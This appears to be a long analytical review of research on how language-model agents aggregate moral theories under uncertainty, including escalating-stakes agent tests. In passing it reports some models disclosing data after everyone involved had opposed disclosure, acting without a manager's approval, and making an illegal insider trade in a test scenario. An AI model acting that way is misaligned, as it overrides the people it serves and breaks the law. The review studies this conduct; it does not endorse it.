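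People and most of the models chose compromises more often than any other option. But how often the models chose them depended heavily on who had written the added options.

| Chose the compromise | Written by people | Written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 69.9% |
| Average of the 15 models | 25.9% | 52.1% |

On average, the models chose compromises written by people about as often as they would have by picking at random. The compromises written by people and those written by GPT-5 belonged to different dilemmas, which could explain some of the gap. But people chose both kinds at similar rates, which makes it less likely that GPT-5 got the easier cases or wrote much better compromises.

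These dilemmas can't replace the health department scenarios because their options have no numerical values. A compromise might have both the largest sum and the largest product, so choosing it would fit either formula.

### Treating groups as moral theories

If each group represents a moral theory and its share of the population represents the credence in that theory, the weighted sum becomes expected choiceworthiness, and the weighted product becomes one way to model bargaining in a moral parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) worked out the second rule's implications in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*.

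On this reading, with equal credence in three theories, proposal two in the health department example wins under expected choiceworthiness, the majority rule and the Borda count. Most participants chose proposal three, so they would be going against all three rules if they treated moral theories as they treated the groups.

In the three-theory example from the first section, multiplying the theories' gains selects C. If each theory's gains are measured from its worst option, A and B each have a product of 0 because at least one theory gains nothing from them, while C's product is about 11. Newberry and Ord's procedure selected A from the same numbers, so the two ways of modeling the bargaining can give different results.

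Multiplying all of theory 2's values by a hundred would multiply every product by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged, so the rule needs no common unit between theories. It is also less prone to fanaticism, although Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that some baselines still allow it.

Choosing the baseline is difficult because theories don't literally bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if bargaining failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates: each theory's worst available outcome, the expected result of following a theory picked at random with probability equal to its credence, and doing nothing.

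When there are only two options and the theories disagree, the worst-outcome baseline gives each option a score of 0 under one of the theories, so both products are 0. A lottery between the options can have a positive product, and the product is highest when each option's probability equals the credence in the theories that favor it. A model that follows the rule and has a credence of 0.8 in theories favoring one action should therefore choose that action 80 percent of the time. In MoralChoice, this would look the same as picking a theory at random, weighted by credence, for each answer.

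The rule's verdict also depends on whether decisions are considered separately or together. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between two moral theories.

| Value on theory 1, theory 2 | Kill one | Let two die |
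|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Under the rule, Jenny should flip a coin for each decision if she takes them separately. If she takes them together, the obvious compromise is to let two die and fund the work on extinction risk. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness leads to that combination either way. A bargaining model could therefore behave differently in a survey that presents dilemmas one at a time than in one that presents them as a package.

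Outside constructed examples, adding and multiplying values rarely give different verdicts. Moore and colleagues applied both methods to Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists values such as honesty and friendship for and against an action, along with how relevant each is. With relevance as the weight, the verdicts differed in 1.5 percent of cases. In one, a man wants to send flowers to his friend's girlfriend in the friend's name to patch things up, and the verdict is against it when the values are added but for it when they are multiplied.

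### Are theories owed a fair deal?

Fairness is a good reason to prefer balanced outcomes between people. The group that saves only $1 under proposal two can complain that the others did well at its expense. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the Nash product to represent an ideal agreement between people, in which everyone expects to be better off than without it.

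A moral theory can't be better or worse off, and ignoring it doesn't wrong it. So multiplying values, which looks like fairness when applied to groups of people, is a form of caution when applied to theories. Maximizing the weighted product is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted average of the logarithm of each theory's gain, and logarithms grow more slowly as gains get larger. The rule therefore gives up some expected choiceworthiness to avoid doing badly on any theory. Someone can want fairness between patients without wanting this kind of caution about their own moral beliefs.

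Defenders of bargaining can reply that the bargaining is a metaphor for a conflict within one person, and that their case never depended on fairness to theories. On their view, the rule is useful because it needs no common unit and gives the same answer however finely a theory is divided into variants. It can also explain why donors split their money in proportion to credence. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, finds such a split intuitively appealing, but justifies it by letting theories own and trade resources instead of by maximizing a product. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a similar idea. But a rule for moral uncertainty has to establish, among other things, whether credence entitles a theory to a share.

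Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the Nash product recommends splitting for the wrong reason. Suppose a donor has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two theories that favor different causes. If the value of a donation is proportional to its size, the rule ranks dividing the money 60/40 equally with holding a 60/40 lottery to decide which cause gets all of it. Donors who want to split their money would probably not be just as happy with the lottery. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the Nash approach was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, but in the journal version (2024) they called it an open question which was better.

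The reply seems to succeed as a defense of bargaining. But if the case for bargaining between theories doesn't rest on fairness, the health department results are little evidence for the rule, because the preference they show may come from fairness.

Some evidence suggests that people also compromise within their own moral judgments. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Guzmán and colleagues in which 71 percent of 1,745 participants chose an intermediate option in at least one version of a war dilemma. Adding values could also explain these choices if each further step toward one moral aim is worth less than the one before.

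Moore and colleagues note that the same formulas apply to one person's conflicting values, though the assumptions behind them may differ, and suggest using their methods to study such conflicts. A researcher could keep the numbers from the health department scenarios but describe one person who is unsure which of three theories is right. If people or models then chose the balanced option less often, fairness between groups would probably explain part of the original result. The numbers would be harder to interpret, though, because 101 units of Kantian choiceworthiness have no obvious meaning, unlike $101 in savings.

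## Agents' decisions as the stakes rise

Someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness should change their decision when enough is at stake on a theory they doubt, even if their credences stay the same, whereas someone who follows their favorite theory should change it only if that theory's ranking changes. Raising the stakes step by step might therefore show which rule a model follows. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans raised the stakes for language models working as agents, which act through software tools instead of answering survey questions.

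The researchers work at the Aithos Foundation, which holds that no single value system can apply universally, so they wanted a test of moral competence that needs no correct answers. They tested whether an agent's decisions are coherent enough for anyone to align it with any set of values, not whether those decisions follow an aggregation rule. They concluded that current agents' decisions are not coherent enough.

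### Three simulated jobs

The researchers gave nine models three jobs. Each job starts with a scripted history and ends with one decision under time pressure.

| Job | Action counted | Reason to hold back | What increases over five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring an industrial site | Entering a code to stop a leak, as an engineer asks | The agent lacks a manager's approval | Harm, from a contained breach to a poisoned wildlife reserve and school |
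| Smart-home support | Recommending an upgrade to a confused elderly customer | The customer declined one before because of cost | Price, from a small fee to half the monthly pension |
| Financial sign-up | Telling a user how the company handles their data | The instructions favor linking to the online policy | Sensitivity of the data, from name and email to medical records |

The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at each level, keeping the numbers and the morally relevant facts the same. Each model faced each of the 25 combinations of level and paraphrase 100 times. They also wrote two versions without a dilemma, in which everyone affected and everyone in charge favors the same option. For example, in one version of the leak scenario a manager approves the intervention, and in the other the leak no longer requires one. Each model faced each combination 20 times in both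 of these versions. In total, each model completed 3,500 trials per job and 10,500 overall, all at a temperature of 0.7.

### Four scores

*Stability* measures how consistent a model's decisions are across paraphrases at the same level. It is 1 if the paraphrases make no difference beyond sampling noise, and about 0 if about half of them always produce the action and the rest never do.

The next two scores use pⱼ, the rate at which a model takes the action at level j, averaged over the five paraphrases. *Monotonicity* measures whether this rate moves in one direction as the stakes rise. Leaving out a correction for sampling noise,

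Monotonicity = |p₅ − p₁| / (|p₂ − p₁| + |p₃ − p₂| + |p₄ − p₃| + |p₅ − p₄|).

Rates of 10, 30, 60, 40 and 80 percent have a net change of 70 points and a total movement of 110, so they score 0.64. A constant rate scores 1. The score doesn't measure the size of reversals, so a rate that alternates between 50 and 55 percent can score 0, just like one that alternates between 0 and 100.

*Decisiveness* measures how far the rates are from 50/50:

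Decisiveness = 1 − 4 × average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) over the five levels.

A constant rate of 50 percent scores 0, 80 percent scores 0.36, and 95 percent scores 0.81. For a single rate, the formula is the same as the one for Kwon and colleagues' confidence score in the Moral Machine study.

*Pareto viability* is 2c − 1, where c is the share of no-dilemma trials in which the model picks the option that everyone favors. A model that always takes the action is right in half of these trials and scores 0.

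The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

### What the agents did

| Model | Chemical spill | Financial data | Smart-home sale | Average | Largest gap between paraphrases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
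| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

In one scenario, Claude took the action almost every time under one wording and almost never under another, though the facts and stakes were the same. Each figure in the last column is the largest of 15 gaps (five levels in each of three jobs). Even a model with a firm threshold could produce a gap like this, because a wording that made the harm sound slightly worse could change its decision at the level nearest the threshold. The wording might not affect its decisions at the other levels, and those could be consistent.

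In the chemical spill scenario, models intervened more often as the harm grew, unless they already intervened nearly every time. Several models did what the engineer asked at every level of harm and also handled the versions without a dilemma correctly, so they scored close to the maximum of 1 even though their decisions didn't respond to the stakes.

Most models recommended the smart-home upgrade less often as its price rose. Claude's rate fell from 96 percent at the first price level to 2 percent at the last. The rates for Llama and Mistral hardly changed. GPT-5.4's rate fell until the fourth level and then rose.

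In the financial job, the sensitivity of the data made little difference to most models, and six of the nine had a decisiveness below 0.20. Claude and Kimi scored highest with opposite policies. Claude disclosed the details nearly every time, while Kimi followed the instruction to hold back 85 to 90 percent of the time. Claude lost points because it often kept disclosing after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had said they would rather read the policy online. Its Pareto viability was 0.43, which means it disclosed in 57 percent of the trials where everyone opposed disclosure, assuming it always disclosed when everyone favored it.

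Libert and colleagues say that a model's standing in one job doesn't predict its standing in another. In their table, however, scores for the chemical spill and the financial job are negatively correlated (about −0.58), although with nine models that could be chance.

Monotonicity was below 0.9 in only five of the 27 combinations of model and job, so the models' decisions mostly shifted in a consistent direction as the stakes rose, even though they were sensitive to wording. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between being coherent about the economic content of a choice and being unaffected by its irrelevant features.

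### What the rules predict

Take an invented version of the chemical spill. An agent has a credence of 0.3 in a theory that favors intervening, with a stake of s, and a credence of 0.7 in a theory that favors waiting, with a fixed stake of 10. If the theories share a scale and each gives 0 to the option it opposes, then

EC(intervene) = 0.3 × s

EC(wait) = 0.7 × 10 = 7.

The expected-choiceworthiness rule switches to intervening once s exceeds 7 / 0.3, or about 23.3. The threshold would be 90 with a credence of 0.1 in the first theory, and 10 with a credence of 0.5.

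The favorite-theory rule recommends waiting no matter how large s gets, because the theory with a credence of 0.7 still ranks waiting first. The table shows how often an agent would intervene under each process, calculated from the noise formula in the MoralChoice section with τ = 2.

| Stake s | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
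| Expected choiceworthiness with noise | 12% | 38% | 73% | 92% | 98% |
| Favorite theory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice of theory by credence | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

With only two options, the majority rule and the Borda count also recommend waiting at every level. The credence-weighted median does too because, as Szabo and colleagues point out, a theory with a credence above 0.5 determines the result alone.

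Rising stakes do reveal differences between the aggregation rules when the credences and values are known. Ecoffet and Lehman set both for their trolley agents and varied the number of people on the main track from 1 to 10. When each theory had a budget of votes for a single decision, the theory with more credence won regardless of the number of people. When the same budget had to cover two trolley problems, the number mattered, because saving a theory's votes for the second problem made sense if little was at stake in the first. When the agents instead rescaled each theory's values by their standard deviation, the number mattered even for one decision.

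Their example also shows how much the threshold depends on the units. Suppose utilitarianism assigns −1 for each person harmed, and a duty-based theory assigns −1 to diverting the trolley toward one person and 0 to doing nothing. With a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, maximizing expected choiceworthiness means diverting the trolley once more than 3.3 people are on the main track. If the duty-based theory assigns −10 instead of −1, which represents the same preferences, the threshold rises to 24.3.

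### Why the escalation can't identify the rule

A single theory can produce a verdict that changes as the stakes rise, so the change alone isn't evidence against the favorite-theory rule. A committed utilitarian might leave a contained breach to the lawyers but intervene when the leak threatens a school. In the smart-home job, Libert and colleagues note that a cheap upgrade plausibly helps the customer and an expensive one does harm. Any theory on which the customer's welfare matters could therefore favor the sale at the first level and oppose it at the last, so Claude's drop from 96 to 2 percent isn't evidence that it was weighing one theory against another.

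Factual uncertainty can have the same effect. The agent has only circumstantial evidence that the leak requires immediate action. If it were certain about morality but thought there was a 30 percent chance that intervening was necessary, the calculation and the threshold of 23.3 could be the same.

Models also respond to stakes when no moral question is involved. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure sum and a 50/50 gamble, and raised the gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 was indifferent between the gamble and a sure sum about 10 percent below its average payoff at the lowest stakes, and 24 percent below at the highest. This gap rose from about 5 to 15 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 0 to 8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that grows more cautious in this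 way could change its decision about a leak as the stakes rise, even if it had no moral uncertainty.

A constant verdict is just as hard to interpret. An agent that intervenes at all five levels might be following its favorite theory, or it might be maximizing expected choiceworthiness with a threshold below the first level. The researchers described the levels without assigning them values under any moral theory, and they didn't ask the models for their credences, so nobody can calculate at which level a model's verdict should have changed.

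A reversal is more informative because it counts against all of these rules. If credences stay fixed and each step strengthens the case for the same option on every theory that responds to it, no process in the table makes the rate fall and then rise. GPT-5.4 may have shown such a reversal in the smart-home job, but its rate is an average over paraphrases, so a wording that had an unusual effect at one level could also have caused the rebound.

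### Is a 50/50 split a defect?

Scherrer and colleagues expected models to have no clear preference in MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios, and were surprised that some did. Libert and colleagues count a 50/50 split as a failure, even though both options in their dilemmas are meant to be morally defensible. They consider such a choice effectively a coin flip, which nobody can predict or explain on moral grounds.

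MoralChoice uses the spread of a model's answers to infer what the model believes, while the agent study uses it to describe how the model will treat people. A model can be very unsure and still act the same way each time, as Susan does when she always divides the vial.

An agent that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times has good reason to avoid randomness, because two customers with identical questions shouldn't get opposite answers arbitrarily. Ecoffet and Lehman also object with the example of a theory that has a credence of 0.1 percent and favors shutting down the internet forever. An agent that picks a theory at random for each decision, in proportion to credence, would probably do it eventually. The chance reaches 63 percent after 1,000 decisions.

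On the other hand, some rules, such as the Nash product, can favor a lottery between two options. An agent following such a rule that intervened 30 percent of the time at every level would have perfect stability and monotonicity, but a decisiveness of 0.16. Even with perfect Pareto viability, its overall score would be only 0.63. The noisy maximizer in the table would have a decisiveness of about 0.50, although its decisions respond to the stakes roughly as expected choiceworthiness requires.

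The decisiveness score also doesn't distinguish indecision from sensitivity to wording, because it is calculated from the average across paraphrases. A model that always acts under three paraphrases and never under the other two is consistent on every prompt, but its average rate is 60 percent, so its decisiveness is only 0.04. Its stability is also about 0, so the overall score penalizes the same fault twice. The paper reports that models with low decisiveness in the financial job gave opposite verdicts to the same prompt about half the time, but the averaged rates can't establish that. Scherrer and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the entropy for each question form before averaging.

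If indecision were an appropriate response to hard cases, models' decisions should vary more across repeated trials when people disagree. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, found no sign of this. Models made the same decision in all five trials about 81 percent of the time when human annotators had split two to one, and 78 percent of the time when the annotators were unanimous. This result doesn't show that every inconsistency is a defect, but it weakens the case for treating inconsistency as a sign of moral uncertainty.

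### Leaving the decision to a person

An unsure agent can also ask a human. Libert and colleagues accept this as a valid response to moral uncertainty, and an agent that always waits for human input gets the top score for decisiveness. But their two-way coding can't distinguish an agent that waits because it thinks waiting is right from one that waits because it doesn't know what is right. In the chemical spill, for example, neither agent enters the code.

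Under expected choiceworthiness, asking is a third action with its own value. In the invented spill, suppose that asking a manager delays the response, so it achieves 60 percent of what intervening would on the first theory. On the second theory it is worth 8, slightly less than waiting. Then

EC(ask) = 0.3 × 0.6s + 0.7 × 8 = 0.18s + 5.6.

Waiting is best if s is below about 7.8, asking is best between 7.8 and 46.7, and intervening is best above that. The favorite-theory rule recommends waiting at every level. An agent that asks at every level is predictable, but on these numbers it would ask both when the matter was too trivial and when the delay was too harmful.

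Most models in *Act or Escalate?* escalated Moral Machine dilemmas about as often with an additional signal in the prompt as without it, which is consistent with a general tendency to avoid such decisions. The study didn't raise the stakes gradually, so it doesn't show whether the models would stop escalating when a delay became dangerous.

Kilov and colleagues count recognizing missing information as part of moral competence. Pareto viability tests something easier, because the prompt already mentions the missing approval or correction and the agent only has to act on it.

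### Can anyone align such agents?

Libert and colleagues conclude that language-model agents "are not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply". Three scenarios are enough to show that a model isn't coherent everywhere, since that takes only one clear failure, but not to show how common such failures are. The researchers say they aimed to demonstrate a method, not to rank models.

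The conclusion also treats coherence as all or nothing. Llama scored 1.00 in the chemical spill and 0.36 in the financial job, so it may be reliable enough for one kind of work but not the other. The researchers don't report how people would score on the same test. People's moral judgments can also depend on how a case is described, but we still think it makes sense to ask whether a person lives up to a set of values.

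The main runs used a single temperature. A separate test of seven mostly older models varied it from 0 to 1 in a scenario about illegal insider trading. DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5 percent of runs at temperature 0, 53 percent at 0.6, and less often at higher temperatures. If the decision depended on a single token, raising the temperature could only move the split closer to 50/50, so the decline above 0.6 suggests that temperature also affects the decision through the text the model writes first. The researchers say this test establishes that their main results don't depend on temperature, but it can't, because it used a different scenario and mostly different models.

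In the separate test, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the illegal trade at any temperature. They also refused in all 27,000 trials with altered wording, names or formatting. The researchers point out that the models may have learned to recognize this published scenario. But if the aim is an agent that doesn't trade on inside information, these models met it in every version tested, even if their behavior elsewhere is incoherent.

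The researchers offer two explanations for the instability and acknowledge that their data fit both. A model may have an underlying policy that wording distorts, or it may have no underlying policy. Alignment through training would be hopeless in principle only if the second explanation is correct, because under the first, training could make the model less sensitive to wording.

Mikaelson and colleagues provide some evidence that sensitivity to wording isn't inevitable. They gave newer models a choice between a sure amount and a simple gamble with an average payoff of 10 tokens, and tested dozens of rewordings and irrelevant additions. The point at which Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 switched to the sure amount hardly moved. Claude Opus 5's moved by almost a token, even after the researchers excluded the most extreme fifth of the variants. The paper describes Opus as the most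 stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, so they show that Opus was the least stable.

A gamble with known odds is easier for a model than a moral dilemma, because the model can calculate the expected value and get the same answer however the question is phrased. Mikaelson and colleagues also tried realistic scenarios in which models avoided risk. The models' decisions stayed nearly constant under rewording when the prompt stated a mechanical consequence of a bad outcome, such as a bridge closing. They shifted much more when the prompt left open whether to maximize a quantity or hold back. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model is stable when the scenario lets it commit to a single norm, whether or not that norm is maximizing expected value. If so, agents will be least stable where moral theories conflict, even if they become very reliable in other cases.

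## What a direct test of the aggregation rules requires

No published study seems to have measured a language model's credences in moral theories and the value of each action under each theory, then compared how well the aggregation rules predict the same model's verdicts. Research on people has a similar gap. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, finds that philosophers have written a lot about how people should choose when unsure what morality requires, but that models of how people actually choose are largely missing.

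Some studies supply part of what a test needs. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, read summaries of 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit. The models scored each one from 0 to 1 for how acceptable it was under justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The researchers then combined the models' scores separately for each theory. They didn't ask how likely each theory was to be right, and they collected one score per theory for each dilemma, whereas an aggregation rule needs a value for every available action.

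*MET* (2026), which covers moral reasoning in several languages, prompts a model to select how it will handle moral uncertainty. The choices include reasoning within the most defensible theory, picking the most probable answer, maximizing expected value and avoiding the most harmful outcome. To check whether the model's verdict follows the rule it selected, researchers would also need its credences and values.

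### Two studies that computed a rule's output

In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) estimated moral classes from people's choices about transport policy and used each class's share as a credence. Szabo and Modgil list the paper among works that use moral uncertainty to combine the values of different groups in a society.

In a hypothetical example, a road policy saves lives but lengthens journeys. One class, with 60 percent of the population, gives it a net value of 10, and another, with 40 percent, gives it −20. Its expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the rule rejects the policy even though most people favor it.

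Standard choice models estimate a group's values relative to the noise in its choices, so a group that chooses more consistently gets larger estimates. Adding these estimates without normalizing them would give that group more influence, even if it has no more at stake than the others.

A class share also describes disagreement between people, each of whom may be certain. Researchers could instead fit classes to one model's repeated answers. But Chawla and colleagues did something similar with rankings and found that models often needed several rankings even for questions about city populations.

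Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built a system that follows the expected-choiceworthiness rule. They trained copies of a small language model, DeBERTa-v3, on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics parts of the ETHICS dataset. The utilitarian model scores an action directly, and the deontological model estimates the probability that it is permissible. The virtue model picks the most fitting of 695 character traits, and the action's score is how positive or negative that trait is.

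The researchers gave the three theories equal credence because philosophers in a 2020 survey were split almost evenly among them. They divided each theory's scores by their standard deviation and added the results. They used a version of the Borda count for theories that only rank actions.

On common-sense moral judgments, the combined system was right 82.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.5 percent for the utilitarian model, 71.5 percent for the deontological model and 77.1 percent for the virtue model. But combining classifiers often improves accuracy, whatever they represent. If three models with these accuracies made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 84 percent of the time.

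When the system compares two actions, it picks the one a majority vote would pick. This is because Takeshita and colleagues calculated the standard deviation over only the actions being compared, since a representative set is hard to choose. If a theory scores the two actions x and y, the standard deviation is |x − y| / 2, and dividing the scores by it leaves a gap of exactly 2, whatever x and y were. Every theory then has the same influence, so the action that two of the three prefer wins.

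Three doctoral students in philosophy also judged pairs of actions. The system's output was consistent with their judgments on 14 of 16 pairs, compared with 13 for Delphi, a model trained on common-sense judgments. The majority rule and the Borda count would have been consistent on the same 14 pairs unless a theory was indifferent between the two actions.

The three theory models may not represent their theories well either. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) argues that the dataset tests knowledge of moral rules, the pleasantness of situations and the recognition of character traits, none of which belongs to only one theory. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the utilitarian labels reflect the well-being of the person described, while utilitarianism considers the well-being of everyone affected. They also didn't test the system on moral dilemmas.

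The system follows the rule because its designers programmed it to, so even a perfect version would provide no evidence about the verdicts of a general-purpose model such as GPT-5. The same is true of Ecoffet and Lehman's agents, whose credences the designer sets. The credences in Martinho and colleagues' work come from people's choices, so they don't describe a language model's uncertainty either.

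### Why two theories and two options are not enough

A dilemma that sets utilitarianism against deontology, with two possible actions, can't distinguish the favorite-theory rule from a weighted majority.

Suppose a model has credence c in theory 1 and 1 − c in theory 2, where c is more than one half, and each theory prefers one of two actions. If the theories prefer the same action, the favorite-theory rule and the majority rule both pick it. If they disagree, the favorite-theory rule picks theory 1's action, and so does the majority rule, because that action gets c of the votes. The rules therefore agree on every dilemma of this kind, so even thousands of verdicts wouldn't show which one the model follows.

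The favorite-theory rule and the majority rule can disagree when three theories have credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If theory 1 prefers action A and the other two prefer action B, the favorite-theory rule picks A, but the majority rule picks B because the theories that prefer it have a combined credence of 0.60. Three theories can divide over two actions in eight ways, and the rules disagree only in the two where theory 1 disagrees with both of the others, so researchers have to look for such cases.

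They also have to vary the size of the gaps between actions and include dilemmas with three actions to distinguish between the remaining rules. Three invented dilemmas are enough for a model that makes no errors.

| | Theory 1 (credence 0.40) | Theories 2 and 3 (credences 0.35 and 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma 1 | A 20, B 0 | A 0, B 10 |
| Dilemma 2 | A 0, B 10, C 5 | A 10, B 2, C 0 |
| Dilemma 3 | A 0, B 10, C 5 | A 10, B 5, C 0 |

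| Rule | Dilemma 1 | Dilemma 2 | Dilemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite theory | A | B | B |
| Weighted majority | B | A | A |
| Borda count | B | B | B |
| Expected choiceworthiness, original values | A | A | B |
| Expected choiceworthiness, values rescaled to 0–1 | B | A | B |

No two rows are the same, so the three verdicts together would identify the rule. In dilemma 2, for example, A has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and B has 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. In dilemma 3, B's expected choiceworthiness rises to 7 because B is now a decent compromise under theories 2 and 3. The majority rule still picks A because it doesn't account for the size of the gaps in choiceworthiness.

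A direct test would also need dilemmas on which theories 2 and 3 disagree. If they always agreed, a critic could count them as one theory with a credence of 0.60, and the favorite-theory rule would then make the same predictions as the majority rule.

Real models also make errors. Suppose a model's verdicts match its rule 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent. An experiment would then need an average of eight or nine dilemmas on which two rules disagree to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the right one. That is a manageable number, provided the credences and values are accurate.

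### How free credences and scales can explain almost any verdict

If researchers can choose the credences and scales after seeing a verdict, expected choiceworthiness is almost impossible to refute. Suppose theory 1 favors A by a gap of g₁ and theory 2 favors B by a gap of g₂. The rule picks A if

c · g₁ > (1 − c) · g₂.

Any credence between 0 and 1 is compatible with either verdict. Even with a credence of 0.01 in theory 1, the rule picks A if theory 1's gap is more than 99 times as large as theory 2's. The rule excludes only an action that every theory ranks below the other one.

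Economists have the same difficulty with factual beliefs. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) gives the example of a woman who is indifferent about paying $10,000 for insurance that would pay out $100,000 if she suffers a loss. If money is worth the same to her whether or not the loss occurs, she must think the loss has a 10 percent chance. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her after the loss, the same indifference implies a chance of about 3.6 percent. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) states formally that choices alone can't reveal beliefs if the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. In moral uncertainty, credence in a theory corresponds to the woman's belief about the loss, and the theory's scale corresponds to the value of money.

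Holding the credences and scales fixed across dilemmas makes the rule testable. Suppose the model reports gaps of g₁ᵢ and g₂ᵢ in dilemma i, and one unit of theory 1 is always worth k units of theory 2. The rule then picks A exactly when

g₂ᵢ / g₁ᵢ < r, where r = k · c / (1 − c).

Because r is the same in every dilemma, one threshold has to explain all the verdicts. If researchers sort 20 dilemmas by the ratio g₂ᵢ / g₁ᵢ, the rule must pick A in every dilemma up to some point and B in every dilemma after it. With two possible verdicts per dilemma, there are 1,048,576 possible patterns of verdicts and only 21 fit the rule, so a model that chose each verdict by coin toss would almost never produce one that fits.

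Each additional theory loosens the test, because it adds another weight that the researchers can adjust.

| Number of theories | Patterns of 20 verdicts that fit, at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 211 |
| 5 | 6,196 |
| 10 | 431,910 |

With ten freely weighted theories, the rule could fit up to 41 percent of all possible patterns of verdicts, so a perfect fit would be weak evidence that the model follows the rule. With 100 dilemmas, that share falls to almost zero.

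Even when the credences and scales are fixed, we can't separate them using the verdicts alone. A credence of 0.5 with k = 1 gives r = 1, and so does a credence of 0.2 with k = 4. We can infer only r from the verdicts, so the credences must come from somewhere else. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which researchers could recover beliefs from behavior because they knew the rewards. A tennis player earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, so, with some further assumptions, researchers can infer from the choice of serve what the player believes about the chance of winning. We can't do the same with moral verdicts because nobody knows how a unit of Kantian value compares with a unit of utilitarian value.

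Other adjustable parts can make the test impossible to fail again. If researchers allow a separate bias correction for each pair of options, the corrections can account for every choice whatever the values are, as a proposition in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) implies. A single correction for position bias across all the dilemmas would be safer. Researchers can't leave the rule completely open either, because a model that maximizes one set of values behaves the same as a model that minimizes the opposite set. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows more generally that researchers can't infer preferences from behavior without assumptions about how the agent plans.

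Szabo and Modgil let the credence in a theory depend on context, so that it can differ even between actions in the same dilemma. They prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness can then select an action even though every theory ranks a different one higher.

Suppose utilitarianism gives A 10 and B 11, and deontology gives A 1 and B 2. If the credence in utilitarianism is 0.9 for A but 0.1 for B, then A scores 9.1 and B scores 2.9, although B scores higher under both theories. Szabo and Modgil argue that this isn't necessarily a flaw. But if a tester could set these credences after seeing the verdict, the rule would be compatible with any verdict. Context-dependent credences are testable only if researchers measure them, or specify how context changes them, before looking at the verdicts.

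### Asking for credences

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide the best template for measuring credences, although they studied factual beliefs. They gave models cases in which something was unknown, such as whether a patient had kidney disease or whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. They used 16 prompts for each of 500 cases in each of three settings. Some prompts asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a decision at given costs or betting odds.

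They then estimated one number between 0 and 1 for each case, representing the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict responses they had held out. For binary decisions, they assumed that

log-odds of acting = a + b · (log-odds of the belief),

with a and b fixed for each prompt. This restriction is essential, because a single number can encode any behavior if the formula linking it to the responses is flexible enough. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly. Probabilities that the models stated directly were relatively good measures of the estimated belief.

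A model's credence in utilitarianism doesn't vary from patient to patient, though. The model has one credence, or at most one for each type of context, so researchers wouldn't have 500 cases to compare. They could instead ask about many narrower moral claims, such as whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's, or whether killing is worse than letting die. They could also present arguments for a theory and measure the model's credence in it again after each one.

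The simplest way to measure a model's credences is to ask it to divide 100 percent among short descriptions of the theories, with an option for "none of these". Another is to ask which of two theories is more likely to be correct, and at what odds. A third is to offer the model a choice between doing what a given theory requires and doing something that is right with a stated probability. The experimenter then varies the probability until the model is indifferent. This method assumes that the model's choice depends only on how likely each option is to be right, since otherwise the stakes would influence the answer.

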